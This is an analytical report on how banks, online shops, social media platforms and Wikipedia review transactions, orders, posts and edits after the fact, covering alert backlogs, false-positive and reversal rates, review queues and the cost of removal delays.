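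Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank accounts between 2019 and 2023, one of them with the help of five employees. According to FinCEN, the bank wilfully failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion. Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus* (2024) quotes official findings that a gap in the bank's monitoring went back to at least 2008. The gap was in the design of the system, so analysts could not have found it by reading their alerts more carefully.

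TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024, agreed to pay $1.8 billion in the criminal case and had to accept an independent monitor. FinCEN fined it another $1.3 billion, and the OCC (2024) fined it $450 million. These penalties are far larger than those Coinbase and Block paid, but TD Bank is also a much larger institution than either and admitted conspiring to launder money, so the difference doesn't prove that regulators consider missing alerts worse than unread ones.

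A backlog of alerts leaves different evidence from a gap in monitoring. Coinbase and Block had lists of unread alerts, which a manager or an examiner could count. TD Bank's analysts could have closed every alert on the day it arrived without reducing the $18.3 trillion in transactions that the bank did not monitor. US examiners regard both monitoring and reporting as "critical internal controls", according to the FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that federal bank regulators share. An examiner judging a bank's alert queue therefore has to check which payments could have triggered an alert.

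### What a false-positive rate measures

Banks and software vendors commonly say that more than 90% of money-laundering alerts are false positives. They usually count every alert that ended without a report as a false positive, so the rate depends on analysts' decisions, which can be wrong in either direction. Some reported activity is innocent, because a firm has to report activity when it has reason to suspect a crime. An alert that an analyst closed by mistake also counts as a false positive. The alerts that Coinbase's contractors closed without a report would have counted as false positives, including those that failed the quality check.

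Even a low error rate among closed alerts can mean that analysts miss much of the activity they should report. If analysts read 1,000 alerts, report 50 and close 950, the false-positive rate is 95%. If a second review then finds that 5% of the closed alerts, or about 48, should have been reported, the corrected false-positive rate is still about 90%, but the analysts reported only about half of the alerts they should have.

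The rate also leaves out activity the software never flagged. A bank could improve the rate by raising its thresholds so that only the most blatant cases produced alerts, but it would then miss more of the less obvious ones. To tell whether its monitoring had improved or only narrowed, the bank would need to know how much suspicious activity fell below the thresholds.

### Letting software decide what analysts see

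A high false-positive rate is the usual argument for machine triage, in which software ranks alerts or suppresses those least likely to matter. If software could remove half of the false positives in the example without losing a real case, analysts would have about 550 alerts to read instead of 1,000. But it is hard to confirm that the software has lost no real cases, because nobody reads the alerts it suppresses.

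New York's rules let firms choose what raises an alert, within limits. A firm must base its monitoring on an assessment of its own risks, test the system before and after introducing it, document its thresholds and the assumptions behind them, and keep checking whether both are still appropriate. These requirements apply whether a compliance officer or a statistical model set the threshold.

Block screened Bitcoin payments using outside vendors' information about links between wallets and terrorism. With one vendor's information, Block's system raised an alert only if more than 1% of the recipient's exposure was to terrorism-connected wallets, and it blocked the payment automatically only above 10%. A payment to a wallet at 5% therefore went through and joined the queue for later review, and one to a wallet at 0.5% went through without an alert. NYDFS objected that sending any amount to terrorism-connected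 wallets is illegal and that Block had no risk analysis to support a threshold above zero.

Triage also depends on customers' risk ratings. Before December 2020, Coinbase often gave individual customers no informed rating when they joined. It missed public records that one customer had faced criminal charges in the 1990s related to child sexual abuse material, so it did not rate the customer as high-risk or apply special controls. The customer made suspicious transactions for more than two years before Coinbase detected them, reported them and closed the accounts. A larger team of analysts might not have helped, because no one would review the suspicious payments until they raised an alert.

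Triage software that learns from analysts' decisions could also create the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe. If analysts routinely closed one kind of alert without investigating, the software would begin to suppress it. The measured false-positive rate would then fall, and the bank might take this as proof that the software works. Checking a sample of the alerts analysts had closed would reveal their mistakes, but only while the software still sent them such alerts.

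Someone therefore also has to check payments that raised no alert. The order against Block, for example, requires a monitor to examine a sample of the company's transactions and determine whether Block properly identified and reported the suspicious ones.

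## Manual review of online orders for fraud

After an online shop accepts a suspicious order, a person can still review and cancel it until the goods ship. A bank that has carried out a suspicious payment, by contrast, may soon be unable to recover the money. The shop also has a strong reason to review orders, because it usually bears the loss if the buyer used a stolen card.

### From the order to the dispute

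*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how one large online merchant sorted its orders in autumn 2019. A statistical model gave each order a risk score between 0 and 1,000. Software accepted orders that scored below 500 (82.1% of the total) and rejected those above 617 (3.2%). The remaining 14.7% went to fraud analysts. The merchant's rules also sent analysts some orders with scores outside this range (6.2% of the dataset), so analysts may have seen about a fifth of all orders.

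Suppose someone buys a phone with a stolen card, and the order scores 560. The analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, the location of the buyer's internet connection, the device type and the history of the card or account. She can accept the order, reject it or escalate it to a senior analyst, who may contact the customer. Escalation is much more likely to lead to the right decision but takes far more time.

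If she accepts the order, the shop ships the phone. The real cardholder may notice the charge only weeks or months later and dispute it. The bank that issued the card then reverses the payment, which is called a *chargeback*. The shop loses the phone and the money and also pays a surcharge. The chargeback is good evidence that the analyst made a mistake, but the reversal window closed when the parcel left, long before the chargeback arrived.

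Digital goods are delivered too quickly for a person to check an accepted order first. A gift card code can reach the buyer within seconds, so the shop must either let software decide alone or hold the code until a person has reviewed the order, in which case the review is approval beforehand.

### How many orders people review

The most recent survey figures come from the *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) by the Merchant Risk Council, a non-profit membership association for people who work in payments and fraud prevention. The survey had 1,278 respondents who do this work at merchants in 37 countries, and only 69 of them were council members. Its co-sponsors, Visa Acceptance Solutions and Verifi, are Visa businesses that sell fraud or dispute services, so they benefit if merchants worry about fraud. They were also partners in the 2025 edition, according to the council's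 *Refund/Policy Abuse Remains the Top Fraud Threat* (2025).

| | All merchants, 2025 | All merchants, 2026 | Council members, 2026 | Other large merchants, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders that people screened | 23% | 21% | 8% | 22% |
| Share of those that merchants declined | 19% | 18% | 22% | 17% |
| Orders that software screened | 52% | 54% | 83% | 52% |
| Accepted orders that proved fraudulent | 3.0% | 3.5% | 0.3% | 4.0% |

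In 2026, merchants therefore accepted about 82% of the orders that people had screened. These figures are respondents' own estimates, averaged across merchants, and the 2026 sample included more Europeans and Latin Americans than the one before. That change probably doesn't explain all of the decline in manual screening. The share of orders screened manually also fell within North America (from 25% to 22%) and slightly within Europe, although it rose in Asia-Pacific.

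Council members screened far fewer orders by hand than other large merchants and reported much less fraud. This doesn't mean that manual review is useless, because members relied more on software and were more likely to sell digital goods and consumer services, and only 52 of them answered the screening questions.

For merchants as a whole, reviewers still seem to make most of the decisions to reject orders. If they screen 21% of orders and decline 18% of those, they decline about 3.8% of all orders, while merchants reject 5.2% in total. This suggests that reviewers account for nearly three-quarters of rejections, though the estimate is rough because it comes from multiplying averages from different merchants.

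Responses in the 2026 report show pressure on staffing. Some 52% of fraud professionals expected spending on staff to stay flat or fall over the next two years, and just over half said fraud prevention had taken up more of their time in the past year. The share who named lower operating costs as their top priority rose from 10% in 2024 to 29%. The questions printed in the report do not cover how long a review takes or how many reviewers a merchant employs.

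### How well analysts judge orders

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested professional fraud analysts on real transactions from the same merchant. The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, when they saw only the transaction details. When they also saw a model's risk score, they decided faster but much less accurately. Adding an explanation of the score recovered only some of the lost accuracy. A shop that shows its reviewers the score to speed up a long queue may therefore get worse decisions.

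However, half of the transactions in the experiment were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of those the merchant's analysts normally review. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so the analysts might catch a smaller share of frauds in their ordinary work. The experiment also counted every mistake equally, whether the order was for $10 or $1,000.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the test with the same three analysts, the normal fraud rate and 500 transactions for each arrangement. They let analysts escalate orders and measured mistakes in money. This time they found no evidence that explanations improved decisions. Both studies relied on three people at one merchant, so other shops cannot assume the same accuracy rates for their own staff.

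For an order worth v dollars, Amarasinghe and colleagues count the two kinds of mistake as follows:

cost of accepting a fraudulent order = α × v

cost of rejecting a genuine order = (β + δ × λ) × v

Here α covers the lost goods, the surcharge and longer-term effects, such as more fraudsters or penalties from card processors. The chance of losing the sale is β, which is below one because the customer may pay another way. The chance that the customer leaves for good is δ, and λ is the value of their future purchases as a multiple of this one. An analyst who rejects every doubtful order will rarely cause a chargeback, but the shop may lose more money from customers leaving than it saves by preventing fraud.

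### Matching cases to analysts

When reviewers are scarce, who gets which case also matters. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system for assigning cases. One model estimates the chance that a case is fraudulent, and a second estimates how likely each analyst is to decide it correctly. The second model learns from past cases with only one analyst's decision each, which is usually all a company has. A solver then divides a batch, such as a day's cases, among the analysts and the software without exceeding anyone's capacity.

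The solver has to assign the whole batch at once, because the best analyst for one order may be more useful on another. Suppose Ana is right on 95% of gift card orders and 90% of furniture orders, while Ben is right on 60% and 85%. Ana is better at both, but if each has time for one order, she should take the gift card and Ben the furniture. They then make 1.8 correct decisions on average, compared with 1.5 the other way round.

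DeCCaF also weighs some mistakes more heavily than others. In the central version of the experiment, one missed fraud counted about as much as 18 wrongful rejections. Alves and colleagues also tried ratios five times higher and five times lower, and tested each of the three ratios with two volumes of alerts.

The data were one million artificial applications for bank accounts, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A separate model first flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF assigned only those. All nine analysts were simulated, with error rates that depended on the details of the application and on the alert model's score. In the central version with fewer alerts, the methods compared as follows, with the cost of one missed fraud as the unit:

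| How the flagged cases were handled | Cost of mistakes per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Software rejected all of them | 4.79 |
| Software decided all of them | 4.58 |
| Random assignment to analysts and software | 4.0 |
| Rival assignment method | 3.63 |
| DeCCaF | 3.4 |

DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4% across the six settings. That figure is close to its average advantage over the rival method, while its average advantage over random assignment was about 13%. In one setting, Alves and colleagues could not tell whether DeCCaF was better than either alternative.

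The gain might differ with real analysts, who could get tired or change how they work. The experiment gave the software only about a tenth of the cases, so it did not test what happens when analysts can handle only a small share. No case had a shipping deadline. Alves and colleagues warn that the system could give the hardest cases to the best analysts, whose records would then look worse. They suggest occasionally assigning cases at random, which would let a company compare its analysts fairly and provide fresh training data.

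### When a holiday peak exceeds the shipping deadline

Suppose a shop receives 1,500 orders on an ordinary day and refers 20% of them, or 300, to five reviewers. Each review takes six minutes, so the team can handle 400 in an eight-hour day. In the holiday peak, orders rise to 4,000 a day and referrals to 800. When the carrier arrives to collect the parcels, 400 referred orders are still unreviewed. If 15% of them are fraudulent, as at the merchant Amarasinghe and colleagues studied, 60 are fraudulent and 340 are genuine.

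The dollar amounts and customer reactions in this example are invented. Every order is for $100, of which $60 pays for the goods and $40 is profit. Shipping a fraudulent order costs the shop $80, which is $60 for the goods plus a $20 dispute fee. If the shop cancels a genuine order, it has a 70% chance of losing the $40 profit and a 20% chance of losing a customer whose future purchases would bring in $100 of profit, so the expected cost is $48. Holding a genuine order for a day has an expected cost of only $7, if 10% of customers cancel and 3% never return. The shop also pays for 40 hours of overtime at $30 an hour to review the held orders.

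| Response to the 400 unread orders | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ship them unreviewed | 60 × $80 | $4,800 |
| Hold them for a day and review them | 340 × $7 + $1,200 | $3,580 |
| Cancel them | 340 × $48 | $16,320 |

Cancelling is by far the most expensive option because most of the suspicious orders are genuine. Holding is the cheapest if reviewers make no mistakes. If they caught only 60% of the frauds, the shop would still ship 24 of them, and the cost of holding would rise to $5,500. Holding costs less than shipping only if reviewers catch at least three-quarters of the frauds without rejecting genuine customers. Temporary staff might not be that accurate, as Coinbase found when it hired contractors to clear its alerts.

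If the shop holds orders but adds no overtime, a five-day peak would leave a backlog of 2,000 orders. The team can review only 100 more orders than it receives on an ordinary day, so clearing the backlog would take another 20 working days. Holding orders also becomes more expensive as Christmas approaches. A customer whose present would arrive on 27 December may well cancel, so delaying an order on the 23rd could cost the shop nearly as much as cancelling it.

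The shop can do better by handling orders according to their risk. If nobody can review an order in time, shipping it is cheaper on average when the chance of fraud is below 37.5%, and cancelling is cheaper above that. Reviewers should therefore start with orders near 37.5%, where either automatic choice has an expected cost of $30. Very safe and very risky orders need review less, because shipping at a 5% risk has an expected cost of only $4, and cancelling at a 90% risk only $4.80. When orders differ in value, reviewers should also prioritize the expensive ones.

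### What chargebacks reveal about mistakes

Order review is easier to manage than most after-the-fact review. A shop can give reviewers more time by delaying shipment, it can estimate the cost of each mistake, and chargebacks eventually reveal many of the fraudulent orders its reviewers approved. A bank looking for money laundering may never get comparable evidence of what it missed.

A reviewer may have been right to accept an order that later led to a chargeback, because some customers dispute purchases they made themselves. In the 2026 survey, merchants attributed 17% of fraudulent disputes to such misuse. They also said they won 16.7% of the disputes in which a cardholder claimed fraud.

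The delay is a bigger problem when sales peak. If the shop accepts riskier orders from late November, it may not see most of the resulting chargebacks until the new year. A manager who checks in mid-December could conclude that the change had done little harm and keep it in place for the busiest week.

A wrongly rejected order produces no chargeback. Some customers complain or try another card, but others shop elsewhere. About two-thirds of the merchants that the Merchant Risk Council surveyed estimated that between 2% and 10% of their orders were false positives. A shop could measure the rate by accepting a small random sample of the orders it would normally reject and waiting to see which ones led to disputes, though it would lose money on the frauds in the sample. In the holiday example, a shop that cancels all 400 unread orders will not find out which 340 were legitimate, whereas if it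 ships them it will eventually learn roughly which 60 were fraudulent.

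## Content moderation on large platforms

Large platforms usually let people post without approval and look for rule-breaking afterwards, so a post can gather readers before anyone reviews it. Reviewers have two kinds of mistake to correct. A post that incites violence may stay up until a user reports it and a reviewer removes it. Software may also remove a legitimate post, such as a journalist's footage of an attack, which stays down until the journalist appeals and a reviewer restores it.

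The platform can reverse either decision at any time, but people will already have seen the violent post, and the journalist's footage may find few viewers if it returns a week after the attack. The faster a post gathers views, the less time the platform has for a useful reversal. If a post gets 90% of its views on the first day, removing it on the second day prevents at most a tenth of the exposure.

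People can inspect only a small part of what a large platform does. In late 2021, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules, according to the December 2022 *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to judge its moderation decisions. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) cites an estimate that Facebook had 15,000 moderators who each handled 600 to 800 items a day. Together they could have reviewed 9 to 12 million items a day, roughly a tenth of Meta's enforcement attempts, spending 36 to 48 seconds on each in an eight-hour day. The comparison is rough because the estimates come from different years.

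### How much harm a late removal prevents

Schneider and Rizoiu treat an online discussion as a chain reaction, in which each post prompts others. The *potential harm*, n\*, is the average number of harmful posts that one harmful post directly prompts, similar to the reproduction number of an infectious disease. The *half-life* is the time a post takes to prompt half of its direct reactions. They cite half-lives of 24 minutes on Twitter, 105 minutes on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram and 8.8 days on YouTube.

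If the platform removes a post after a delay Δ, the post has by then prompted

n\*(Δ) = n\* × (1 − (1 + Δ/c)^−θ)

harmful posts directly. Here c is 30 seconds and θ, which follows from the half-life, sets how quickly people lose interest. Those posts prompt others in turn, so without moderation one harmful post leads on average to 1/(1 − n\*) posts in total, including itself. The share of harm that removal prevents is

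1 − (1 − n\*) / (1 − n\*(Δ))

Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to tweets from the second half of 2022. For the hashtag #climatescam, which people use to dispute climate change, the median potential harm was 0.75 and the median half-life 7.48 minutes, which makes θ about 0.25. One harmful post therefore leads to four in total if nobody intervenes. Removal after 24 hours reduces this to 2.84, a reduction of 29%. The same formulas give the results for other delays:

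| Delay before removal | Direct reactions already posted | Harmful posts in total | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.00 | 75% |
| 10 minutes | 53% | 1.67 | 58% |
| 1 hour | 70% | 2.10 | 47% |
| 24 hours | 86% | 2.84 | 29% |
| 5 days | 91% | 3.14 | 21% |

Cutting the delay before removal from an hour to ten minutes prevents more harm than cutting it from five days to one. Even instant removal prevents only 75% of the harm, because the total includes the original post.

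The 29% figure also rests on the generous assumption that the platform finds every harmful reaction and removes each one 24 hours after it appears. If the platform removed only the original post, the total would fall from 4 to about 3.6, a reduction of 10%. The model also assumes that harmful posts spread like other posts on the same topic, and it counts posts instead of readers.

Discussions under #americafirst had a longer half-life, about 14 minutes, but removal after 24 hours prevented only 13% of the harm. A typical harmful post there prompted 0.44 others, so there was less harm to prevent. Schneider and Rizoiu conclude that people who flag posts should focus on the most contagious ones, with a potential harm above 0.8, where timely removal can still prevent more than half of the harm.

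Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, estimated how many people see illegal posts. They simulated 10,006 accounts that post messages and reshare what appears in their feeds, using follower relationships taken from Twitter. In each time step, the platform removes each illegal message from every feed with a fixed probability. The chance that an illegal message survives for t days is then exp(−t/τ), where τ is the average delay before removal.

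Removal cut views, the number of people reached and the share of illegal posts in feeds by about 95% or more when the average delay was below nine hours. With a delay of one day, views and people reached fell by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal no longer noticeably reduced the share of illegal posts in feeds.

The 60% is much higher than Schneider and Rizoiu's 29% for the same delay, partly because the simulated removals happen at random times. When the average delay is 24 hours, the platform removes 31% of illegal messages within the first nine. Each removal also deletes all the copies at once, whereas in Schneider and Rizoiu's model every harmful reaction stays up for its own 24 hours. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* describes a third model, in which the platform stops all posts on a false story. Stopping them within 30 minutes reduced their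 number by 93.8%, and stopping them after four hours reduced it by 55.6%. In all three models the early hours matter most, but the estimates for a particular delay depend heavily on what a removal covers.

Measurements suggest that removals on Facebook often come too late. In *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025) tracked public posts by news providers in English, Ukrainian and Russian. They used how quickly posts gathered likes, comments and shares to predict how much more engagement each removed post would have received. Removals prevented only 24% to 30% of that predicted engagement. Edelson told Northeastern University (2025) that moderation has to work as fast as the software that recommends posts. Most of the removed posts were spam, so these percentages may not apply to threats or violent footage.

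### How long illegal posts stay online

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to remove illegal content "expeditiously" but sets no number of hours. Earlier German and Austrian laws gave them 24 hours for obviously illegal posts. For each removal, platforms submit a statement of reasons to a public database, with the dates on which the user posted the content and the platform acted. Truong and colleagues used the statements from 2024 that gave illegality as the reason:

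| Platform | Statements | Estimated average time online |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

These averages are probably too low, because the curve Truong and colleagues fitted gives little weight to the longest delays. The large gap between TikTok and YouTube comes partly from the kinds of content they removed. About 92% of YouTube's cases were copyright violations, which stayed up for an average of 276 days. For hate speech, the averages were 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok. TikTok took one day to remove content that endangered children but 54 days to remove fraud.

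In their 2024 transparency reports under the DSA, most platforms reported a median of under 24 hours between receiving a notice about a post and acting on it. Both sets of figures can be right, because the reports measure the delay from the notice and the database measures it from when the user posts. Truong and colleagues infer that much of the delay comes before anyone flags the post. If so, that part is detection latency, which hiring more people to review reports would hardly reduce. A legal deadline that starts with the notice would not cover most of it either.

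The database doesn't record when a platform first learned of a post, so the two parts of the delay cannot be separated case by case. Truong and colleagues' sample is also unusual because it leaves out the more than 99% of removals that platforms attribute to breaches of their own terms. Platforms cite their terms because doing so spares them a legal assessment.

Some posts matter mainly before a particular date. *When transparency falls short* reports that YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and Pinterest took longer to moderate content after the 2024 European Parliament election, especially in late August and early September, possibly because they were only then dealing with posts from the election period. A false claim about a candidate has little effect on the result once voting has ended, so removing it in September would be too late to protect the election, even if people were still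 reading it.

### Facebook's queue simulator

Once someone has flagged a post, the delay depends on the review queue. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah et al., 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook used to plan its queues. The company had thousands of reviewers with different languages and skills, and a review could take from a few seconds to many minutes. Arrivals and staffing changed over time, so managers could not rely on standard queueing formulas. Testing changes on the live system was also difficult, because reviewers shared queues and a change to one queue could delay another.

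QUEST replays past review jobs under different rules or staffing. Facebook built it to help decide how many reviewers to hire, which queues to give them, which automated decisions people should check, and which posts to review first.

In one example, managers considered giving a second queue to reviewers in Texas, who had 1,660 hours available. This would have raised their workload from 1,601 hours to 1,653 and their utilisation from 96.4% to 99.6%. In the simulation, the average time from a job's arrival to a decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343 (about 3 minutes to 22). Spare time shrank by a factor of 8.4 and the average time to a decision grew by a factor of 7.1. The simple formula for one reviewer, in which the time to a decision grows by the same factor as spare time shrinks, would therefore have predicted the increase fairly well.

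According to Lykouris and Weng, Meta ranks Facebook posts for human review by predicted views, severity and the time a review takes, so reviewers do not necessarily take the oldest post first. If two posts are equally severe and equally quick to review, the one with more predicted future views goes first. A post that has already reached millions but is now getting few new views drops down the queue, because reviewing it can prevent little of its harm.

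Managers also have to balance urgent posts against time limits for ordinary ones. Makhijani and colleagues tested a rule that gives each job the priority

p(escalate) + α × f(t)

where p(escalate) is the estimated chance that the case needs urgent attention, and f(t) rises with the time it has waited. Increasing α meant that fewer jobs missed their time limit, but urgent cases waited longer. In another test, giving extra weight to posts about politics, health and Covid-19 increased the share of them that people reviewed, while the overall share of widely viewed posts that people reviewed fell.

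QUEST takes the length of each review from past records, so its simulated reviewers don't hurry or tire as the queue grows. Real reviewers may, so a plan that looks safe in the simulation could still lead to worse decisions.

### Meta's cross-check programme

Under a programme called cross-check, Meta deliberately left some posts up while they waited for further review. It wanted to avoid mistakenly removing posts by users on special lists, who included politicians, news organisations, celebrities and large advertisers. When a moderator or software flagged a listed user's post, Meta left it up and sent it to a team that knew the user's region. If that team also judged that the post broke the rules, it went to the Early Response Team, which could allow exceptions. Difficult cases could then go to lawyers, communications staff and policy experts, and finally to senior executives. A post could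 therefore go through five reviews, including the one that first flagged it, while remaining fully visible.

The process ended as soon as any reviewer found no violation, so Meta removed a post only if everyone who reviewed it agreed that it broke the rules. Suppose each extra reviewer independently clears 10% of harmful posts by mistake. After two extra reviews, 81% (0.9²) of the harmful posts still come down. After four, only 66% do. Extra reviews protect legitimate posts, but under this rule each one also makes a harmful post more likely to stay up.

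The delays were long even by Meta's own standards:

| Measure | Time |
|---|---|
| Target for the regional team's review | 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity |
| Average time to a final decision | More than 5 days |
| Average for posts from the US | About 12 days |
| Average for posts from Afghanistan and Syria | About 17 days |
| Longest time in the queue | 222 days |

If a post spread like those under #climatescam, removing it after 12 days would prevent about 18% of the harm, compared with 47% if it were removed after an hour. These figures come from Twitter, so the comparison is only a guide, but Meta told the Board that most views happen when content is fresh.

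In one case, a football star with more than 100 million followers posted intimate images of another person without consent. According to press reports cited by the Board, the video stayed up for over a day and people viewed it 56 million times on Facebook and Instagram. Meta blamed a backlog. It told the Board that it had never intended to have a permanent backlog and that the waiting posts were probably of low severity. The Board objected that Meta had kept putting more posts into the programme than its reviewers could handle, and that not all of the delayed posts were low-severity.

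From 2021, Meta also used software to select flagged posts by other users for an extra review. Regional teams had to deal with the listed users first, so they often did not reach these posts. If nobody reviewed a post within two to four days, it left the queue and Meta carried out the original decision, such as removing it. Of the posts that reviewers did reach, about 80% broke no rule, or about 70% in a later period. Meta was therefore probably removing many legitimate posts without this extra review, although the error rate may have been lower among posts that the software ranked as less urgent.

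Because there were too few reviewers, a celebrity's harmful post stayed up until someone reviewed it, and an ordinary user's legitimate post could come down without review.

The Oversight Board recommended that Meta hide severe violations during the extra review and employ enough reviewers for the posts it selects. In response, Meta promised to separate users listed for business reasons from those listed for human rights reasons wherever possible, to use reviewers who speak the relevant language where it can, and to audit the lists every year. It refused to let users apply for protection because it expected people to abuse the process. Meta said it had already sped up decisions and reduced the risk of backlogs. In April 2024 it renamed the part of the programme for listed users Secondary Sensitive Entity Review.

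### YouTube with fewer reviewers in 2020

YouTube normally uses software to find potentially harmful videos and then sends them to human reviewers, according to its post *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*. In spring 2020 the pandemic kept many of those reviewers at home. YouTube chose to let software remove more videos and accept more mistakes, rather than limit removals to what the remaining staff could handle. It said that it put the safety of its community first. For some videos, a person may have first reviewed the decision on appeal.

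Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives the number of removals, MyJoyOnline the number of appeals and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* the number of reinstated videos. The last three rows follow from those figures:

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
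| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated | About 40,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals per 100 removals | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Appeals that succeeded | About 24% | 49% |
| Reinstated videos per 1,000 removals | About 7 | 14 |

Users appealed almost the same share of removals as before, but their appeals were twice as likely to succeed. About three-quarters of the additional appeals succeeded (about 121,000 of roughly 159,000). This suggests that the additional removals were much less accurate than the earlier ones, as YouTube had expected.

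The two quarters differed in more than staffing. International Business Times' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos* reports that YouTube also attributed the rise in removals to people at home making more videos, though it would not say how many more they uploaded. Some appeals may also have concerned videos removed in the previous quarter. But more uploads alone would not explain why the success rate of appeals doubled.

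Facebook had also sent many moderators home, but it reported less enforcement. A platform short of reviewers may therefore leave up more harmful posts or remove more legitimate ones, depending on what its software does when no reviewer is available.

YouTube has since reported how many views videos had before it removed them. From April to June 2022 it removed over 4.4 million videos, and software was the first to flag 93% of them. More than 72% of the videos that software flagged first had fewer than ten views when removed, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines implementation update for Q2 2022*. This measures prevented exposure better than hours online does, but it counts videos, not views. If 720 of 1,000 removed videos had five views each and another had a million, almost all the exposure would have come from that one video.

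### What a reversal rate measures

In the second quarter of 2020, YouTube reversed 49% of the removals that users appealed. This is not a reliable estimate of the error rate for all removals, because people whose videos broke no rule have more reason to appeal. Reinstated videos made up only 1.4% of all removals, but that figure would understate the error rate if many people with a good case never appealed.

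Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 5% of the removals are mistakes. One in five people whose post it wrongly removed appeals, as does one in 100 of the others. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, the results are:

- 50,000 × 0.2 = 10,000 successful appeals
- 950,000 × 0.01 = 9,500 unsuccessful appeals

The reversal rate on appeal is 51%, ten times the true error rate, but successful appeals amount to 1% of removals, a fifth of the true error rate.

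A change in the published reversal rate is also ambiguous. If the platform's error rate doubled to 10%, the reversal rate would rise to 69%. If the error rate stayed at 5% but a longer appeal form discouraged half of the people with hopeless cases, the reversal rate would rise to 68%. Comparisons between the platforms' appeal figures under the DSA have the same problem, because a platform that makes appealing easy may attract more hopeless appeals and so report a lower reversal rate.

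Meta judged cross-check by a similar figure, the share of flagged posts that the extra reviewers cleared. It wanted this "overturn rate" to be high, since a low one would mean it was checking the wrong posts. The rate varied between 30% and 90% for listed users. The Board pointed out that the rate does not measure whether the final decisions were correct.

A platform could estimate its error rate by rechecking a random sample of its decisions. If 5% of removals were mistakes, a sample of 2,000 removals would contain about 100 mistakes. Harmful posts that the platform left up are much harder to find this way, because they make up a small part of what people see. Makhijani and colleagues report that hate speech accounted for about 0.1% of views on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020, so reviewers who checked 10,000 randomly chosen views would expect to find about ten views of hate speech.

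## Volunteer patrol of new pages and edits on Wikipedia

Wikipedia publishes most edits immediately and relies on volunteers to find the bad ones afterwards. It keeps the earlier versions of each page, so someone who spots a false sentence can usually restore the previous text in seconds, even years later. But a correction doesn't reach people who have already read the mistake, or the websites and books that have copied it. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) mentions an article about "Jar'Edo Wens", an invented Aboriginal Australian god. At least one nonfiction book had listed him as real before editors exposed the hoax in 2015.

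English Wikipedia checks contributions in several layers. A program called ClueBot NG automatically reverts obvious vandalism. Volunteers watch recent changes, some using software to review edits faster. New articles also go into a queue called new pages patrol, where volunteers with a special permission check them. According to Wikipedia's New pages patrol page, these reviewers look first for serious problems such as attacks on people, copied text and vandalism. An article passes if it is suitable for inclusion, even if it isn't good. Trusted authors can receive a permission called "autopatrolled", which lets their articles skip the queue.

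### When the anti-vandalism bot stopped

ClueBot NG went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, treated these outages as natural experiments and compared how quickly Wikipedia's other defences removed bad edits with and without the bot. Without it, the overall time to revert an edit almost doubled. A smaller share of the edits made during the outages was reverted at first, but volunteers and other software eventually dealt with the bad edits that remained.

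The bot therefore mainly saved time. Without it, Wikipedia's volunteers still caught the vandalism it would have caught, but later. If a page gets steady traffic, vandalism that stays up twice as long reaches twice as many visitors, even if someone eventually removes it. When YouTube was short of human reviewers in 2020, by contrast, its software made more mistakes.

One reason may be that Wikipedia doesn't depend on a single review queue. If the people watching recent changes miss a bad edit, a later reader can still catch it. Readers are more likely to catch a swear word in a popular article than a plausible false date in an obscure one.

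The outages happened 15 years ago, and the bot's role has changed since. ClueBot NG's daily reverts have gradually declined, according to a later discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, where developers track changes to Wikipedia's software. The participants weren't sure whether edits had improved or whether other defences, such as filters and restrictions on who may edit certain pages, were stopping more bad edits.

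### Ninety days out of search results

A new article may get few readers until search engines list it. English Wikipedia therefore adds a "noindex" tag to unreviewed articles, which is a request that search engines leave them out. The tag disappears when a reviewer approves the article or when the article is 90 days old, whichever comes first. Wikipedia's page on controlling search engine indexing gives the same 90-day limit and states that search engines can ignore the tag.

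Editors first agreed in 2012 to put a noindex tag on unpatrolled articles, with no time limit. Supporters of the proposal on Wikipedia (2012) expected little delay for good articles, because writing an article took much longer than checking it. When developers introduced the tag in 2016, they limited it to 90 days, assuming that reviewers would finish within that time. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Extend PageTriageMaxAge (noindex) for unpatrolled articles at enwiki* records this history in a discussion that began when the assumption failed. By mid-2022 the queue held 14,000 articles, and reviewers asked for the tag to stay on each article until someone had checked it.

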